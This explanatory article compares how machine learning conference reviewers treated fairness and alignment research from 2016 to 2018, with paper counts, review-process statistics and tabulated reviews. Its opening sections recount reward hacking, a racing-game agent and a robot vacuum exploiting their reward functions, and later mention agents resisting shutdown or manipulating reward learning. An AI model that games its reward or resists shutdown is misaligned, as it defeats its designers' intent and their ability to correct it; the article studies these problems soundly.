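# Why machine learning reviewers accepted fairness more readily than alignment research, 2016–2018

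## What were fairness and alignment research, and how were papers judged?

Fairness and alignment are two branches of research on machine learning, in which computers learn from data and feedback instead of following rules written by a programmer. Fairness researchers define, measure and try to reduce discrimination between groups or individuals in the decisions of learned models. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Between 2016 and 2018, fairness became an accepted subject at the main machine learning conferences, while alignment remained marginal. These conferences included the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, called NIPS until late 2018).

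Reviewers may have contributed to this difference, but a subject can also be rare in a conference's proceedings because few people submit papers on it. Its standing in the field can also change for reasons that have little to do with peer review.

### A loan and a boat race

*Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, by Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, uses a toy example of a bank that gives every applicant a credit score and lends to those above a cut-off. The bank makes $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default, so lending is profitable on average only when the chance of repayment is above 70 percent. The applicants belong to two groups, blue and orange, which repay equally often but whose scores are spread differently. If the bank ignores colour and uses the most profitable single cut-off for everybody, the orange group gets fewer loans, and the bank turns away a larger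 share of the orange applicants who would have repaid than of the blue ones.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, found the same pattern in 301,536 real American credit scores from 2003. At a score of 620, a common cut-off for prime-rate loans, black people who did not go on to default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who did not default. The criterion they proposed, equal opportunity, looks only at people who would repay and requires the same approval rate for them in each group:

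$$\Pr\{\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=1\} = \Pr\{\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=1\}$$

Here $\hat{Y}=1$ means that the bank approves the loan, $Y=1$ means that the applicant repays it, and $A$ is the protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex for which discrimination is illegal or considered wrong. In *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, Chouldechova and Roth (2018) call definitions of this kind statistical, because they equalise an average across groups. Individual definitions instead constrain how a model treats particular pairs of people.

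A boat race gives a plain example of an alignment problem. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei (December 2016), describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and comes to favour those that earn a higher score. The rule that assigns the score is the reward function. In the game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the course, but not for progress around it. The OpenAI team assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but its scores averaged 20 percent above those of human players.

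An older case of the same kind comes from the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) repeat it in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which first appeared in 2015. A robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, and can empty its own container, will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again, although its owner wanted a clean floor. One remedy they suggest is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a reward function from a person's behaviour instead of taking it from a programmer. Another line of work concerns corrigible systems, which do not resist when people try to shut them down or change them. Alignment research in these years also included work on unwanted side effects and a good deal of mathematics about idealised agents that nobody could yet build.

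*Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, reserved the word "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) applies it to any AI system that behaves according to the values of some person, institution or humanity as a whole. The boat agent is a small alignment failure that anyone can reproduce under the wider definition, but at most an analogy under MIRI's, and in 2016 there was no smarter-than-human system to test.

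The loan model and the boat agent nonetheless fail in much the same way. Each does well on the metric its designers chose but badly on something they cared about and left out. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), a retrospective, describes fairness research as a move away from "a single metric of performance", and Clark and Amodei blame the boat's behaviour on "imperfect but easily measured proxies". If reviewers favoured one subject over the other, the structure of the problem is probably not the reason.

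### Where each subject stood at the start of 2016

Fairness research began in data mining, the branch of computer science that looks for patterns in large databases. *Discrimination aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008) studied rules that a program extracts from past records and a lender then applies to new applicants. It showed that deleting the protected attribute from the data does not guarantee fair rules, because other background knowledge can stand in for it. For example, neighbourhood stood in for race in redlining, the refusal of credit to whole districts. Pedreschi and colleagues tested their results on a German credit dataset. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gave a general definition, under which a classifier is fair if it treats similar individuals similarly. The definition assumes a measure of how similar two people are for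 the task at hand, which the paper called hypothetical. The paper also gave an algorithm for making a classifier as useful as possible while meeting this definition.

The community formed around the Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning workshops, or FAT/ML. The first met on 12 December 2014 in Montreal as part of NIPS. In *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, its organisers, Hardt and Barocas, drew on a White House report from that year, which had warned that decisions based on big data could discriminate unintentionally. The technical questions they posed in the NeurIPS listing for the workshop included how to keep a classifier accurate while removing bias, and which formal fairness properties are meaningful. Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist who attended, was delighted that the workshop existed. In *Fairness, accountability, and transparency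 in big data models* (2014), a post on her blog mathbabe, she recalled leaving her job in 2011 to study these questions, when she knew of nobody else paying attention to them.

Fairness was still a small subject in January 2016. Chouldechova and Roth, writing in October 2018, describe "a trickle of papers" each year from 2008 on and say that interest exploded in the previous two years. By then the subject had its own conference, FAT*, which first met in New York in February 2018 with 17 peer-reviewed papers. ACM FAccT announced beforehand that more than 450 people were expected to attend. Researchers could submit fairness papers to FAT* from the autumn of 2017, so a count of fairness papers at NIPS alone will miss part of the field's output.

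Alignment research began mostly outside the conferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. Burden et al. describe the work before 2014 as largely theoretical, and say that funding and experiments grew after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that year. MIRI's theoretical agenda of December 2014 set out three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying beneficial goals formally, and ensuring that the agent cooperates while its programmers correct their mistakes. Of its six supporting papers, one was on corrigibility and one on learning values. The other four dealt with idealised decision theory, reasoning under logical uncertainty, self-improving agents and realistic world-models.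 In July 2016 MIRI renamed this programme "Agent Foundations" to distinguish it from a new agenda on advanced machine learning systems. A NIPS reviewer who looked up alignment research in early 2016 would have found rather little machine learning in it.

The field was also tiny. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and MIRI did almost all of the work in 2014, on $1.75 million between them, and that spending reached about $3.3 million in 2015. MIRI was still the largest technical group at the end of 2016, with seven research fellows. Google DeepMind probably had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had only just arrived, and OpenAI and Google Brain had perhaps one each. These figures are rough, come from conversations, and leave out mainstream work on verification and control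 that might have proved relevant. Russell was already publishing on the subject at the University of California, Berkeley, but the Center for Human-Compatible AI opened only during 2016, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. *FHI Annual Review 2016* reports an internship programme in AI safety and machine learning and two papers that connect the subjects. One FHI researcher, Jan Leike, won a best student paper award that year at UAI, a conference on uncertainty in AI, for a theoretical result on reinforcement learning. So people from these institutes could do well with technical reviewers, at least when their papers read as ordinary theory.

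Many more people sympathized with the general aim than worked on the research. Over 8,000 people signed an open letter based on Russell and colleagues' article, but the article's priorities ranged from labour economics to computer security, and signing did not commit anyone to working on reward functions. Russell and colleagues also felt the need to answer people who had called the agenda "anti-AI".

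### Why a conference paper counts for so much

Machine learning researchers build their careers on papers at a few annual conferences, which review quickly and publish full-length work, rather than on journal articles as in most sciences. Universities and company laboratories look at those papers when they hire, and doctoral students plan their years around the deadlines. A subject whose papers do not get into the main track (the peer-reviewed proceedings, as opposed to workshops and invited talks) is therefore a risky choice for a student. Because other disciplines rely more on journals, the call for papers for the first FAT* conference let authors publish only an abstract, so that they could still send the full paper to a journal in their own field.

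NIPS was one of the most sought-after of these venues. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) calls it "top-tier" and reports that submissions grew by nearly 40 percent over the previous year while attendance more than doubled, to 8,000. In 2016 the organisers received 2,425 papers from 5,756 authors, and 3,242 reviewers wrote 13,674 reviews. A dozen or so full-time alignment researchers could hardly have written a noticeable share of these papers, whatever reviewers thought of their work.

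### From submission to decision at NIPS 2016

Area chairs are senior researchers who oversee the reviews of a set of papers and decide which to accept. The organisers first chose 100 of them, each with 20 to 30 papers, from about 350 nominations. They took into account how the previous year's submissions were spread across subjects, which gave a new subject with few earlier submissions little claim to a specialist chair. The reviewers came from a pool of invited researchers and a pool of authors who had volunteered when they submitted their own papers. About a third of all reviewers were PhD students.

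Chairs and reviewers then looked through the list of submissions and bid on them, choosing among "not willing", "in a pinch", "willing" and "eager". Software combined the bids with two measures of fit, one from comparing the paper's text with the reviewer's own profile and one from comparing the subject areas that each had ticked:

$$\text{score} = b\,(s_{\text{affinity}} + s_{\text{subject}})$$

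Both measures of fit ran from 0 to 1, and the bid $b$ from 0.25 to 1, so a reluctant bid could cut a match to a quarter of its strength but could not rule it out. People bid little. Shah and colleagues counted 816 papers with at most five positive bids from reviewers, and 1,090 with none from area chairs, so the software had to match many papers using only their text and subject areas. The subject areas were not much help to either field, because the list of 62 that NIPS (2016) published has entries for kernel methods, bandit algorithms and "Privacy, Anonymity, Security", but none for fairness or AI safety. The organisers' comparison of acceptance by area therefore cannot isolate either field.

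Each paper went to about six reviewers. The area chair picked one senior reviewer, and the software assigned two from the invited pool and three volunteers. The chair also had to check that at least three of the six were highly competent to judge the paper.

Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 5 on technical quality, novelty, potential impact or usefulness, and clarity. A 5 meant award level (about one submission in a thousand), a 4 meant good enough for a talk (the top 3 percent), and a 3 meant good enough for a poster (the top 30 percent). A 2 was below the standard of the conference and a 1 was "low or very low". Reviewers had to justify the scores in writing, flag any fatal flaw and state how confident they were. The organisers replaced the single mark out of ten used in earlier years partly so that area chairs could steer discussion towards "facts" and away from "opinion".

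Of the four scores, potential impact was the one that a reviewer's opinion of a whole subject could most easily affect. The scale tied each number to a share of the submissions but did not specify what kind of impact to judge. One reviewer might take it as influence on later machine learning papers, another as benefit to the world. Someone who thought that superhuman AI was a century away, or that lending discrimination was a matter for lawyers, could in good faith give a well-executed paper a 2 for impact. Such a score did not automatically lead to rejection. The organisers computed no overall mark and set no cut-off, and they gave an important role to the written comments and the discussion, though the same opinion could appear there too.

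Authors could read the reviews and reply, with one part of the reply for the reviewers and another that only the area chairs saw. Shah and colleagues found that scores changed little afterwards. Reviewers and chairs discussed the papers, and then the chairs decided in pairs, each pair taking joint responsibility for all of its papers and sending hard cases to the two program chairs. They accepted 568 papers, or 23 percent. Of these, 45 became talks, which the program chairs chose from the pairs' nominations with an eye to variety and to "novel and thought provoking ideas". (The organisers' own web page gives slightly different totals, 2,406 submissions left at the end and 46 talks.)

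Review was double-blind, so authors and reviewers were not told each other's names, though a reviewer might guess an author from the topic or a preprint online. Area chairs, who made the decisions, knew both, so the reputation of an institute such as MIRI could in principle count for or against a paper at that stage.

Chance also played a considerable part in decisions. Shah and colleagues cite a controlled experiment at NIPS 2014 that found high disagreement between reviews. They measured less disagreement in 2016 than in 2015, but they had no true ranking of the papers to check decisions against. The organisers assumed that some good work had been rejected, and set up an online exhibition of rejected papers whose authors were willing to show them. Since about three in four papers were rejected, an alignment researcher could learn very little from one rejection about what reviewers thought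 of alignment.

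## Did fairness papers fare better than alignment papers?

Between 2016 and 2018, NIPS published at least 22 papers that were plainly about fairness and at least eight that were plainly about alignment. Fairness therefore did better by count, but it is much harder to tell whether it also had a higher acceptance rate, because nobody has published how many papers of either kind the conference rejected.

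### Counting the papers

The titles for 2016 come from ML Anthology's *NeurIPS 2016*, which lists 569 papers, one more than the organisers' own total. The titles for 2017 and 2018 come from the conference's lists, NeurIPS (2017) and NeurIPS (2018). The 2018 figures are minimums because they cover only roughly the first three-quarters of that year's list, plus two fairness papers named in a notice from Germany's Saarland Informatics Campus, *Five MPI-SWS papers accepted at NIPS 2018* (2018).

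A fairness paper here is one mainly about discrimination or bias against people in what a model learns or decides. An alignment paper is one mainly about how an agent can find out what people want and act on it, or how people can stay able to interrupt the agent. Most papers can be classified by title, but a keyword search for "safe" or "fair" would pick up unrelated work. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) is about games like poker, and *The Everlasting Database: Statistical Validity at a Fair Price* (2018) is about reusing one dataset for many statistical questions.

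The borderline alignment papers are mostly general methods for inferring rewards or tasks from demonstrations, or for keeping a reinforcement learning agent within safe limits. Someone building a warehouse robot could use them as well as an alignment researcher. *The Helper-AI Problem* is borderline because its human and its AI already share a reward function and disagree only about how the world works. The one borderline fairness paper treats fairness as one of several goals a classifier might have to meet.

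| NIPS | Fairness | Borderline fairness | Alignment | Borderline alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 | 1: *Satisfying Real-World Goals with Dataset Constraints* | 1 | 2: *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*; *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* |
| 2017 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 4: *Multi-View Decision Processes: The Helper-AI Problem*; *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*; *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*; *Adaptive Batch Size for Safe Policy Gradients* |
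| 2018 | at least 10 | 0 | at least 3 | at least 8: *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning*; *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance*; *Variational Inverse Control with Events*; *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*; *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*; *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*; *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*; *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* |
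| Total | at least 22 | 1 | at least 8 | at least 14 |

The three fairness papers of 2016 covered equal opportunity (by Hardt, Price and Srebro), fairness in bandit problems (where a program learns by repeatedly choosing among options), and removing gender stereotypes from numerical representations of words. They made up about half a percent of the programme. The only clear alignment paper that year was *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan, in which a person teaches a robot what they want by choosing instructive demonstrations.

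The four papers from 2017 were *Inverse Reward Design*, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The three from 2018 were *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* and *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. None of the eight has "alignment" in its title, whereas most fairness papers have their subject in the title. A count based on titles therefore probably misses more alignment papers than fairness papers.

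How marginal alignment looks depends a good deal on the last column. With every borderline case included, the totals are at least 23 for fairness and at least 22 for alignment. In *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, a survey for the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna (2016) counted the first of the borderline papers as relevant to long-term safety. That paper's algorithm explores an unknown environment while avoiding situations the agent cannot reverse.

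But engineers wanted machines that would not wreck themselves long before anyone spoke of alignment, and a reviewer could accept such a paper without any opinion about advanced AI. The narrow count is the better guide to how alignment did as a subject in its own right. The wide count suggests that the conference was quite willing to publish the techniques alignment researchers rely on. (Both counts leave out adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. Some safety researchers would include them, and well over a dozen titles in 2018 concern them.)

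The table leaves out the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the other leading general conference. It also grew fast, from 322 papers in 2016 (ML Anthology, *ICML 2016*) to 621 in 2018, when it received 2,473 submissions (ICML, 2018). The clearest evidence from ICML is its prizes.

### Prizes, talks and workshops

ICML (2018) gave two best paper awards and three runner-up awards, and one of each went to a fairness paper. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, by Liu, Dean, Rolf, Simchowitz and Hardt, shared the top prize with a paper on adversarial examples. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, by Hashimoto, Srivastava, Namkoong and Liang, was a runner-up. No paper on alignment in the narrow sense won an award. Five awards are a small sample, but a prize committee chooses from papers that reviewers have already accepted, so the unknown submission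 numbers matter less here. Fairness papers surely made up less than two-fifths of the 621 accepted. By the summer of 2018, people with influence at ICML thought some fairness work was among the best in the field.

Fairness was also more prominent than alignment at NIPS 2017. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, gave a keynote called "The Trouble with Bias", and Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt taught a tutorial on fairness in machine learning. Organisers choose keynote speakers and tutorials, so their choices are evidence of the subject's standing but only weak evidence of how anonymous reviewers scored its papers.

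Alignment also had a success at the same conference, where the organisers selected *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) for an oral presentation. Only about 8 percent of accepted papers had become talks the year before. *Inverse Reward Design* considers a designer who writes a reward function with certain situations in mind, such as driving on clean roads, and an agent that later meets snow and drives too fast. The proposed agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. It infers which true rewards could have led the designer to write that one, and plans cautiously where those rewards differ. The abstract includes the terms "negative side effects" and "reward hacking", both standard concerns of alignment research. An openly alignment-minded paper could therefore reach the top few percent of submissions, despite whatever resistance the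 subject met.

Alignment researchers more often met in workshops. Krakovna picked out six NIPS 2016 papers relevant to long-term safety, and only two were in the main track. Of the others, one was in a workshop on deep reinforcement learning and three were in Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, a workshop that covered both near-term and long-term problems. These three dealt with agents that have an incentive to manipulate how they learn their reward, the drawbacks of making a robot too compliant about being switched off, and agents that forget past catastrophes and repeat them. NIPS 2017 hosted a workshop called Aligned Artificial Intelligence.

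Workshop papers do less for a career, but Krakovna was pleased with the amount of safety work in 2016. Her main complaint was that too much of it was on inverse reinforcement learning.

### When each subject got a category

NeurIPS's *Call for Papers* (2016) listed five technical areas and named neither fairness nor alignment. NeurIPS's *Call for Papers* (2017) listed nine areas and included "Fairness Accountability and Transparency" as an item under Applications. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2018) kept that item. None of the three had an entry for AI safety or alignment.

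If NIPS still matched papers to reviewers partly by subject area in 2017, the new entry meant a fairness author could reach reviewers who had declared an interest in fairness, while an alignment author still had to pick an area such as reinforcement learning. The calls also allowed chairs to reject out-of-scope papers without a full review. They described their lists of areas as incomplete, so an unlisted subject could still be in scope. A paper on learning rewards fitted easily under reinforcement learning, but one on how an idealised agent should reason about unproved mathematical statements had a weaker claim to be in scope.

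Still, the listing of fairness as a subject in the call for papers was probably more a result of the field's success than a cause of it. NIPS accepted three fairness papers in 2016, when its call did not list the subject. The call from ICML (2018) listed no subjects and invited papers "on all topics related to machine learning", and fairness papers won two of the five prizes.

### The organisers' test for bias

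Did NIPS reviewers favour some subjects over others? Shah and colleagues tried to find out for 2016 by comparing how submitted and accepted papers were spread across subject areas. They used a chi-square test, which adds up the gaps between the number of papers observed in each cell of a table, $O$, and the number expected if every area did equally well, $E$:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

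When there is no real difference between areas, the test statistic tends to be close to the number of degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of areas. Shah and colleagues report a statistic of 57.51 with 62 degrees of freedom and $p = 0.60$. If reviewers had treated all areas alike, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 60 percent of the time. (With 62 areas there should be 61 degrees of freedom, which matches the reported p-value, so the 62 looks like a slip that doesn't affect the result.) The organisers concluded that they could see no bias for or against any area.

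That is reassuring about the large areas, but it doesn't show how fairness or alignment fared, since neither was among the 62. A fairness paper would have fallen under a category such as "(Other) Classification" or "(Other) Machine Learning Topics", and *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* would most naturally have gone under reinforcement learning, with many other papers. If reviewers had been harsh on alignment and generous to the rest of reinforcement learning, the area's total could still have looked ordinary.

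A separate category would not have helped much either, because the test has very little power to detect bias against a small area. Suppose that alignment had been an area with ten submissions. At the overall acceptance rate of 23 percent, reviewers would accept 2.3 of them on average. Now suppose that they rejected all ten. In the usual form of the calculation, which sets accepted papers against rejected ones, this adds about 3 to the total:

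$$\frac{(0-2.34)^2}{2.34} + \frac{(10-7.66)^2}{7.66} \approx 3.1$$

The total would have had to reach about 90 to be significant at the 1 percent level that Shah and colleagues used. Reviewers could have rejected every paper in a field of that size and the test result would hardly have changed. Shah and colleagues warn that finding no obvious bias does not mean there was none.

A more suggestive analysis of theirs linked any two NIPS 2015 reviewers who had reviewed the same paper, and found a tight cluster with few links to everyone else. Most reviewers in the cluster worked on reinforcement learning, and it included 50 of the 78 who gave that as their main subject. Such a group judges papers by the standards of one community, which may be stricter or laxer than those of other reviewers. Most of the narrow-sense alignment papers were about reinforcement learning and most fairness papers were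 not, so the two subjects could have met different standards without any reviewer holding a view about either. However, the organisers found no such cluster in 2016, so it cannot explain decisions from that year.

### The missing denominator

Only the number of accepted papers is public for either subject, and that number equals the number submitted multiplied by the acceptance rate. If one field submitted 40 papers and had 12 accepted, while another submitted six and had three accepted, the first would have four times as many papers in the proceedings but an acceptance rate of 30 percent, against 50 percent for the second. Someone who saw only the proceedings would conclude that reviewers preferred the first field, although the acceptance rates suggest the opposite.

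The suspicion would also be weakly supported, because three successes in six attempts give a standard 95 percent interval of about 12 to 88 percent for the underlying rate. Even a complete record of one year's alignment submissions would be consistent with almost any account of how reviewers felt.

If NIPS had accepted papers on both subjects at its overall rate for 2016, the 22 fairness papers would imply about 94 submissions over the three years, and the eight alignment papers about 34. Alignment researchers therefore did worse than the average author only if they submitted more than about 34 papers of this narrow kind. Many of the few full-time alignment researchers wrote for other venues, but the field grew after 2016, and some of the people who wrote these papers worked on alignment only part of the time. Together they may have submitted 34 papers, but not necessarily more, so alignment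 could easily have ended up with eight accepted papers even if reviewers treated it like any other field.

Even if we knew how many papers of each kind were submitted, acceptance rates alone wouldn't show whether reviewers were biased, because the papers may have differed in quality. If alignment papers were on average less finished than fairness papers, equal treatment would give them a lower acceptance rate. If they were better, an equal rate could hide a bias against them. Chance also affects which papers are accepted. Shah and colleagues found that, among the top 30 percent of the 2016 submissions by score, pairs of reviewers agreed about which of two papers was better barely more often than they would have by chance, so a difference of one accepted alignment paper in a given year means very little.

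### Alignment work that appeared elsewhere

Several of the best-known alignment papers of the period never appeared in the NIPS main track, but two of them were almost certainly not rejected from it. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, on what it takes for an agent not to resist a shutdown signal, and *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, on agents that learn to predict one another, both appeared at UAI in the summer of 2016. NIPS had a deadline of 20 May that year and barred papers that another conference had already accepted or was still considering, so neither paper could properly have been submitted to NIPS 2016. They might have been submitted the year before, but no public evidence suggests it.

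*The Off-Switch Game*, a mathematical treatment of when a robot will let a person turn it off, went to IJCAI, a general AI conference, in 2017. MIRI's *Logical Induction* (2016) runs to well over a hundred pages, and NIPS allowed eight. MIRI could have submitted a short version, but it had its own reasons for publishing little at these conferences. DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presented a set of small test environments for unsafe behaviour, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared as a preprint a month after the 2016 NIPS deadline. There is no public record of whether either was submitted.

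The workshop papers are the most ambiguous. Workshops usually take submissions after the main conference has announced its decisions, so a workshop paper may be work in progress or a rejected paper. The three that Krakovna found at Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild could be either.

NIPS could have cleared up some of this by publishing all its reviews, but in 2016 and 2017 it committed to publishing them only for accepted papers. From 2018, the call for papers let rejected authors make their submissions and reviews public. Those reviews would still be a poor substitute for the full record, because few people want to publicize a rejection, and those who feel that reviewers treated them unfairly have the most reason to.

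## What did the reviewers write?

NIPS published the reviews of the papers it accepted, including those on fairness and alignment. Shah and colleagues analysed the 2016 scores but not the written comments, where prejudice against a whole subject would be most likely to show.

Seven of these papers make a reasonable first comparison, and three of them are about fairness. Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) is about removing gender stereotypes from word embeddings, which represent words as numbers. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) calls a prediction fair if it would have been the same had the person been born a different race, for example.

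The other four are about alignment. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) and *Inverse Reward Design* are both about a machine that has to work out what a person really wants. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a person watches two examples of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one, and the agent learns a reward function from many such choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) contains a proof that nobody can recover a person's goals from behaviour alone, even by favouring the simplest explanation.

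NIPS accepted all seven papers, which limits what their reviews can show. Reviews that dismissed alignment as science fiction would most likely be of rejected papers, and those reviews are private. Reviewers who knew that NIPS might publish their comments may also have softened their criticism. The published reviews do show which weaknesses the conference was willing to overlook in each field.

### Twenty-seven reviews side by side

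In the table below, a review counts as calling the work important if it describes the problem, or the paper's contribution to it, with that word or one about as strong. "Interesting", "valuable" and "relevant" don't count. The objection listed is the most serious one, which is sometimes a matter of judgement. NIPS published the reviewers' stated confidence in 2016 but not in 2017 or 2018, and it published no scores in any of those years. None of the 27 reviewers objected to speculation about advanced AI, so the table has no column for that objection.

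| Paper | Reviewer | Important? | Main objection | Wants more tests or data? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fairness** | | | | | |
| Hardt and colleagues | 1 | Yes | Proofs and figures too terse | No | Expert |
| | 2 | Yes | Hard to follow, confusing figures | No | Confident |
| | 3 | Yes | Assumes unbiased training labels | No | Less confident |
| | 4 | No | Hard to find the actual algorithms | Yes: comparison with other fair classifiers | Expert |
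| | 5 | No | May equalise groups by adding errors in one | No | Confident |
| | 6 | Yes | Labels may be unfair, definition unconvincing | No | Confident |
| *Man is to Computer Programmer* | 1 | Yes | Too narrow a focus on gender | No | Expert |
| | 2 | No | Crowdsourced word pairs need justifying | Yes: standard language tasks, annotators outside the US | Confident |
| | 3 | No | Too simple, unsuitable for NIPS | No | Confident |
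| | 4 | No | Limited technical contribution | Yes: language tasks, more analogies | Confident |
| | 5 | No | Gender direction rests on one word pair | No | Confident |
| *Counterfactual Fairness* | 1 | No | Strong assumptions, selection bias ignored | Yes: tests where the assumptions fail | – |
| | 2 | Yes | Unclear, and a simpler method might do | No | – |
| | 3 | Yes | None | No | – |
| **Alignment** | | | | | |
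| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | 1 | No | Usefulness in practice not shown | Yes: real data | Confident |
| | 2 | No | Loose proofs, straightforward results | No | Confident |
| | 3 | No | Theory not deep, motivation unclear | No, but wants real-world scenarios | Confident |
| | 4 | No | Two proofs wrong or unclear | No | Confident |
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* | 1 | Yes | Little theory, no guarantees | No | – |
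| | 2 | No | Trivial extension of earlier methods | No | – |
| | 3 | No | Incremental, one result unexplained | No, but wants more analysis | – |
| *Inverse Reward Design* | 1 | Yes | Only toy problems | Yes: a real task, with a person giving the reward | – |
| | 2 | No | Central calculation confused | No | – |
| | 3 | No | Undefined terms, confusing figures | No | – |
| *Occam's razor* | 1 | No | Strong claims with little evidence | Yes: experiments with people | – |
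| | 2 | No | One confusing step in a proof | No | – |
| | 3 | Yes | First theorem already known, key assumption unsupported | No | – |

Seven of the 14 fairness reviewers called the work important, against three of the 13 alignment reviewers. Nearly all of this gap comes from two papers. Four of the six reviewers of the equal opportunity paper called it important, and none of the four reviewers of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* did. Among the other five papers, three of eight fairness reviewers and three of nine alignment reviewers did. A looser definition of "important" would also narrow the gap, because one reviewer of *Inverse Reward Design* thought the topic "highly relevant" to the NIPS audience and another saw real-world relevance in it.

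Reviewer 3 of the equal opportunity paper wrote in 2016 that the typical NIPS reader did not know the concept of fairness in learning. But the same reviewer could explain in a couple of sentences why it mattered, using their own example about hiring. Reviewer 3 of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* thought that the paper's value depended on how realistic or important its model was, and asked the authors to explain this. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gave no example until page six. A reader of the alignment paper needed it to provide the kind of motivation that a reader of the fairness paper could supply themselves.

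### Weaknesses that reviewers overlooked in fairness papers

The most serious objection to equal opportunity was that it assumes the outcomes recorded in the training data, such as who repaid a loan, are unbiased. Reviewer 3 pointed out that a model trained on prejudiced hiring decisions will learn the prejudice, and that the method does nothing about this. The authors' reply did not persuade Reviewer 3, who still called the assumption "a major flaw" but backed the paper because it would inspire discussion and further research. Reviewer 6 raised much the same objection but still found the methods very interesting. Reviewer 4, who knew the area well, was "a little torn" because the authors had not compared their approach with the many existing ones.

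The reviewers of *Counterfactual Fairness* weighed its strengths against its weaknesses more explicitly. Reviewer 2 described it as a concept paper, one whose main contribution is a definition or a way of posing a problem, and gave it a weak accept. They thought it was important, but that a concept paper ought to be much clearer. Reviewer 1 listed its contributions as a definition, an algorithm and some experiments, and wrote that their value "declines steadily" in that order, but considered them enough for acceptance overall.

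Reviewers treated the less famous fairness papers similarly. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) was accepted even though Reviewer 3 complained that it had no experimental results, "not even synthetic", and doubted that some of its definitions captured fairness at all. Reviewer 2 called it an important start on an area that clearly needed study.

*From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (2017) takes envy-freeness from economics, where a division is fair if nobody would prefer someone else's share. Reviewer 3 called the paper's contribution to core computer science "not huge" but did not see this as a problem, since fairness in machine learning was still poorly understood. Two reviewers of *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) likewise valued the conceptual contribution above the technical one.

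*Equality of Opportunity in Classification* (2018) received one of the most critical sets of reviews in the sample. Reviewer 1 thought the authors did not understand a basic problem with their experiment, which trained a classifier for one distribution of data and tested it on another. Reviewer 2 doubted that the paper was novel enough, and Reviewer 3 found a conceptual error in how it treated causal diagrams. All three called the subject important, and NIPS accepted the paper. Without the scores, it is impossible to say how many of them recommended acceptance.

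In one case an area chair's reasoning is public too, because an author posted the complete file online. The file is for *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?*, by Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, which NIPS accepted in 2018. They criticize methods that use a protected attribute to train a model but not to make decisions, and argue that setting a separate cut-off for each group is more accurate and more transparent.

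The three reviewers gave the paper scores of 6, 4 and 7, where 6 meant "marginally above the acceptance threshold". The reviewer who gave it a 4 said that lack of novelty was the biggest factor. The one who gave it a 7 said that it did not "fit the mold of a traditional NIPS paper". The area chair then read it in full, decided that it was important foundational work, and considered its simple proofs of key facts "a selling point". The reviewer who had voted to reject said in discussion that they could live with acceptance.

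A fairness paper that NeurIPS accepted in 2019, just after this period, had a similar reception. According to its meta-review (the area chair's written explanation of the decision), the reviewers found its technical contribution and experiments lacking. But they thought its ideas were more interesting than those of most papers and were "willing to take a chance" on it.

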